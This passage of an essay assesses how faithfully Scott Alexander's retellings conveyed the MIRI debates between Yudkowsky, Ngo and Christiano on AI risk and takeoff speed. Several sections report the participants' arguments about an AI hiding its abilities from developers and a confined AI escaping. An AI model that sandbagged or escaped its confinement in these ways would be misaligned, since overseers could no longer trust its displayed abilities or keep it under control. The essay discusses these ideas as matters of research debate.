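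Ngo hoped only that the winning streak of tool AIs would last until somebody had used an AI to make the world safer. That hope is much smaller and harder to refute than the one Alexander attributed to him, when he wrote that the discussion was about whether the streak "can continue forever" and that Ngo was hopeful it might.

### What Yudkowsky said about probabilities

At the end of the January retelling, Alexander remarked that the dialogue was about concepts and contained hardly any probabilities. He couldn't say how likely an AI was to become an agent by accident. He also wondered whether a confined AI could be intelligent enough to be useful but not to escape, and how likely the first one was to fall within that range, so he asked Yudkowsky.

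Yudkowsky answered with a rule for discounting other people's confidence. If something looks 99% likely to work, it has "maybe a 50% chance of working in real life", even if the person judging it is a great pessimist about security. If "some loony optimist" gives it 60%, the real chance is below 1%.

The two discounts are fairly similar as odds, though they look very different as percentages. Yudkowsky lowers the pessimist's 99% to 50%, which takes the odds from 99:1 to 1:1 and so divides them by 99. He lowers the optimist's 60% to 1%, which takes the odds from 1.5:1 to 1:99 and so divides them by about 150, and he allows for a larger discount.

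This doesn't answer either of Alexander's questions. The rule needs a starting estimate, and Alexander had asked because he didn't have one. Someone who thinks a question-answering AI is 99% likely to stay harmless can use the rule to reach 50%, but won't learn from it why the AI would become an agent or how intelligent it could be before it escaped. Yudkowsky has a defensible reason for such a rule, since designers tend to overlook the ways their own plans can fail, but he gave no evidence here for the size of the discount.

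The exchange shows that Alexander consulted Yudkowsky about the subject before publishing, but not that Yudkowsky had read a draft or approved of how Alexander presented the dialogue. Their later chat is more useful for judging Yudkowsky's view of the presentation, because he disagreed there with Alexander's suggestion that GPT-2 had the goal of imitating text.

### Christiano's one chance in three

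In the April retelling on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the "gradualist torch" had passed from Robin Hanson to Christiano. He adds that he learned only from talking to Christiano that this was relative, since Christiano still thought there was about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff. Christiano had given a similar figure, 30% for a hard takeoff, in his February post on the Olympiad bet.

Alexander put the correction near the top of the post but didn't apply it throughout. Close to the end, he writes that Christiano believes "everything will grow at a nice steady rate", while Yudkowsky expects the same until everyone suddenly dies. Alexander prints the phrase in quotation marks, but the wording is his own. Christiano doesn't believe it, since he gives a fast takeoff one chance in three.

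Christiano's probability of about one third for a fast takeoff also limits how much anyone could learn about the two men from the outcome. Even if Yudkowsky were certain of a fast takeoff, seeing one would only triple the odds in his favour. Alexander's contrast between a gradual world and a sudden one makes the same event look like a complete refutation of Christiano.

In March 2022, in the question session hosted as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Christiano wrote that he had "a broad distribution over worlds" and usually answered questions with probabilities. He compared his method to drawing random samples of the future. He couldn't work out any sample fully, so he relied on intuitions about which features go together, and occasionally tested those intuitions by trying to fill in the details of one sample.

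Soares explained in the same session why he and Yudkowsky distrusted reasoning about features. People can lose track of which features are compatible, like someone who claims to be picturing a number that is both odd and even. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't support the claim, because the person has to produce a single number with both properties. Soares thought almost nobody hopeful about AGI visibly tried to describe a single detailed world with all the properties they hoped for.

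This disagreement about method affects how to read a passage Alexander quotes in April, in which Yudkowsky complains that Christiano has no right to conclude that one "dominant mainline" describes how the future ought to go. Christiano said in March that he didn't think "mainline" was a great concept for describing probabilities over the future, except in unusual cases. He also thought Yudkowsky was overselling his own way of thinking, and said this was why he had joined the discussion. So each man thought the other was too sure of a single story. Alexander assigns each of them a single story, repeating the way both were already being misread.

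Alexander is also careless about who supplied the analogies. In the April retelling he accuses both men of "reference class tennis", which means trading analogies until each side has one that suits it. He lists "computers and ships" among Christiano's preferred comparisons, although he himself had taken such examples from Grace and Nintil. Christiano could reasonably object to being accused of overusing examples that Alexander had found.

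### How well the participants understood one another

Alexander was working from conversations in which the speakers often disagreed about what had been said. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed abstractions in their second conversation, Ngo paraphrased Yudkowsky to check that he had understood. In his paraphrase, the success of deep learning without recursive self-improvement wasn't a strong point against recursive self-improvement, and it wasn't a good reason to doubt consequentialism unless people should expect another such surprise before AGI.

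Yudkowsky replied four minutes later that the two ideas were very different and that consequentialism was much simpler. He neither accepted nor rejected the paraphrase, even though Ngo had asked about only two sentences and both men were at their keyboards. Any silence from Yudkowsky about a blog post of several thousand words would therefore tell us very little.

Christiano's problem was instead that Yudkowsky told him what his own view implied. Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo should have surprised Christiano. This frustrated Christiano because Yudkowsky kept leaving out his point about how few people had invested in Go. Alexander's April retelling includes that point, so it represents Christiano better here than Yudkowsky did in the conversation.

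Even people who had worked in the field or followed it for years had to guess at Yudkowsky's vocabulary. In the March session, a commenter called Vaniver asked why other people seemed to speak less often than Yudkowsky from their "mainline", meaning roughly the future they actually expect. Shah replied that this seemed such an obviously bad way to reason that he must be misunderstanding it. After several more exchanges, Vaniver said that the word came from Yudkowsky's usage in the dialogue, and that Vaniver's reading of how he used it was a guess.

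Vaniver's question began with a quotation from Ngo's assessment of the debate, which is the best evidence of what Ngo thought the debate had been about. Ngo didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but didn't think they were compelling enough to support everything Yudkowsky based on them. He thought differing attitudes to high-level abstractions had held the discussion back and would probably hold back further debate, so he suggested that people try to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to "rederive his conclusions" and look for clearer cruxes from there.

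Alexander's January retelling presents the disagreement as one about what kinds of AI are possible. Ngo came to see it as a disagreement about how much anyone can infer from a very general theory. Readers could not have learned this from the retelling, but most of the argument about theories took place after the transcript Alexander was reviewing.

### Summaries the participants could correct

The participants did better in their shared written summaries. One correction took Ngo and Yudkowsky three days in September 2021. Ngo had summarised Yudkowsky as believing that alignment techniques "will not be good enough" to build an AI that can safely perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky objected that the techniques were currently far from being on course to be good enough, but that saying they "will not" be was giving up.

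Ngo changed the phrase to say that the techniques would be very far from adequate. Yudkowsky wrote that this had the same problem, because his prediction of failure was conditional on what people did, and they could do something else. Ngo then added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky agreed that this fixed it.

Alexander's January retelling contains an error that Ngo had removed, presenting Yudkowsky's conditional forecast as unconditional. It opens with Yudkowsky telling other researchers that "their clever solutions will fail" and "they are doomed". The tone is joking, and a few paragraphs later Alexander says only that Yudkowsky considers the task extremely hard. But the transcript he was reviewing included the corrected sentence and the comments explaining why the correction mattered. Leaving out the condition takes away a reason to change course and suggests that people needn't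 bother.

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post saying it was obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment. Readers argued about how seriously to take the date. Alexander's opening did not accurately report what Yudkowsky had said in September 2021, but it was close to what Yudkowsky was willing to write seven months later.

Participants also gave clear verdicts in written comments. In the document of 25 September, published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky began his comment on Ngo's passage about memorising and understanding with the word "Correct", then raised his doubt about systems built like GPT.

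That disagreement is more precise than the one in the January retelling. Alexander contrasts AIs that memorise shallow patterns with agents that search for deep ones, as if these were two kinds of machine. Ngo thought the first could grow into the second, and took no strong position on how many new designs this would need. MIRI had published Ngo's document before Alexander wrote, but Alexander had limited himself to the first transcript.

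Shah also let other people check his summary, posting a draft for the Alignment Newsletter and revising it after comments. In the March session he said that in the newsletter he was usually "trying to represent the whole discourse", and kept his own beliefs for a separate opinion section. Alexander mixes summary and opinion, which makes for better reading, but a participant who wants to object must first work out which sentences are meant to be about him.

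Shah credited Ngo with five separate replies to Yudkowsky:

- People might use AIs without world-destroying intelligence or agency to save the world, for example by doing alignment research.
- An AI might state plans without carrying them out.
- Developers might constrain how an AI reasons about consequences, which would reduce the risk.
- An AI's main aim might be to produce plans with certain properties, such as deferring to its user, rather than to bring about an outcome.
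- Countries and companies might agree not to use dangerous systems, though Ngo and Yudkowsky had barely discussed this.

Alexander covers the plan-stating AI at length, turns the AI that helps with alignment into a tool AI, and leaves out the other three. Shah covers all five, and Yudkowsky's answers to most of them, in a fraction of the length, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Alexander uses the extra length for examples that Shah doesn't include, such as GPT-∞ and the addict with one dollar left.

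Shah was also more accurate than Alexander about where Yudkowsky located the danger. In Shah's newsletter summary, Yudkowsky answers that the optimisation behind a plan can be lethal even if no agent inside the system wanted the plan's goal. Alexander's retelling had put a malevolent agent inside GPT-∞.

### Christiano in his own words

In June 2022 Christiano posted a long list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He was responding to *AGI Ruin*, not to Alexander, but the list covers several points that Alexander had attributed to him two months earlier.

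Alexander guessed most accurately about self-improvement, where he imagined that Christiano expected AI to take over research from humans gradually. In June Christiano wrote that AI self-improvement would most likely look like AIs doing research and development the way humans do. He expected them to get better at this gradually, and didn't think that being intelligent enough to self-improve was a crucial threshold.

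Alexander had included no reply from Christiano to Yudkowsky's argument that a dangerous AI may hide its abilities. Christiano replied in June that developers constantly train AIs to do things that look impressive. This training selects strongly against any system that holds back, he argued, so by the time an AI can design nanotechnology, others will have done something slightly less impressive.

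This answer works well if the AI's training covers the ability it would hide, but less well for abilities that nobody tests.

The April retelling makes Christiano sound more hopeful about warning signs than he was. Alexander writes that in a slow takeoff "it will become obvious" that a terrifying AI revolution is under way, leaving time to prepare and get governments on board. But Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a serious risk of catastrophe each year. He also thought there was a good chance that the world would respond totally unproductively even with a consensus.

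Alexander's sentence is defensible, because people may notice a revolution long before they agree that it could kill them. Factory output and company profits could double while politicians argued about jobs. But he goes straight from noticing the revolution to preparing for the danger, and Christiano didn't think that noticing would lead to preparing. Christiano also thought AI could easily go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority in a few years, which would leave governments little time to settle the argument.

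Christiano also rejected the search for a pivotal act, though Alexander's account of the April debate doesn't mention this. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ordinary ways, none of which had to be decisive alone. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. The first two resemble Ngo's suggestions from September 2021, so readers who came to the debates through Alexander missed an idea that Yudkowsky's two opponents shared.

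### Readers who started with Alexander

Other people then summarised the retellings. An Effective Altruism Forum digest of the April post makes a minor error in giving the wrong date for it. More seriously, it includes Christiano's claim that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but leaves out Yudkowsky's answer.

Without Yudkowsky's reply, a reader can't tell what he and Christiano disagreed about. In the reply, which Alexander quotes in full, Yudkowsky objects that Christiano's "before" implies "5 years before" when it might mean "5 days before". He doesn't dispute that the mediocre AI would arrive first, but the length of the gap matters because people could do something useful with five years. Alexander printed both sides but said he found Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor confusing, so a summariser looking for something to cut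 would naturally choose that part.

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* used the April retelling more carefully. The piece was an entry in a 2022 competition at the University of California, Berkeley, for distillations (clearer rewritings of existing research). Its author discovered the discussions through Alexander's post, found it "incredibly clear and informative", and wanted to do something similar for other conversations in the series.

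Alexander's retelling led at least one reader to the transcripts, and that reader went on to explain more of them to others. This is good evidence that the retelling worked as an introduction, but much weaker evidence that it was accurate, because people who learn the positions from a summary tend to read the originals with the summary in mind.

The entry takes its summary of the Christiano debate from Alexander, and explains Christiano's view of evolution with Alexander's example of a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Christiano never used that example, and it doesn't capture his point that individual animals gain little from sharing knowledge, because the chief executive would profit from a sales department straight away. A reader could fairly object that no real company would make such a mistake, and wrongly conclude that Christiano's argument is flawed when the flaw is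 in Alexander's illustration.
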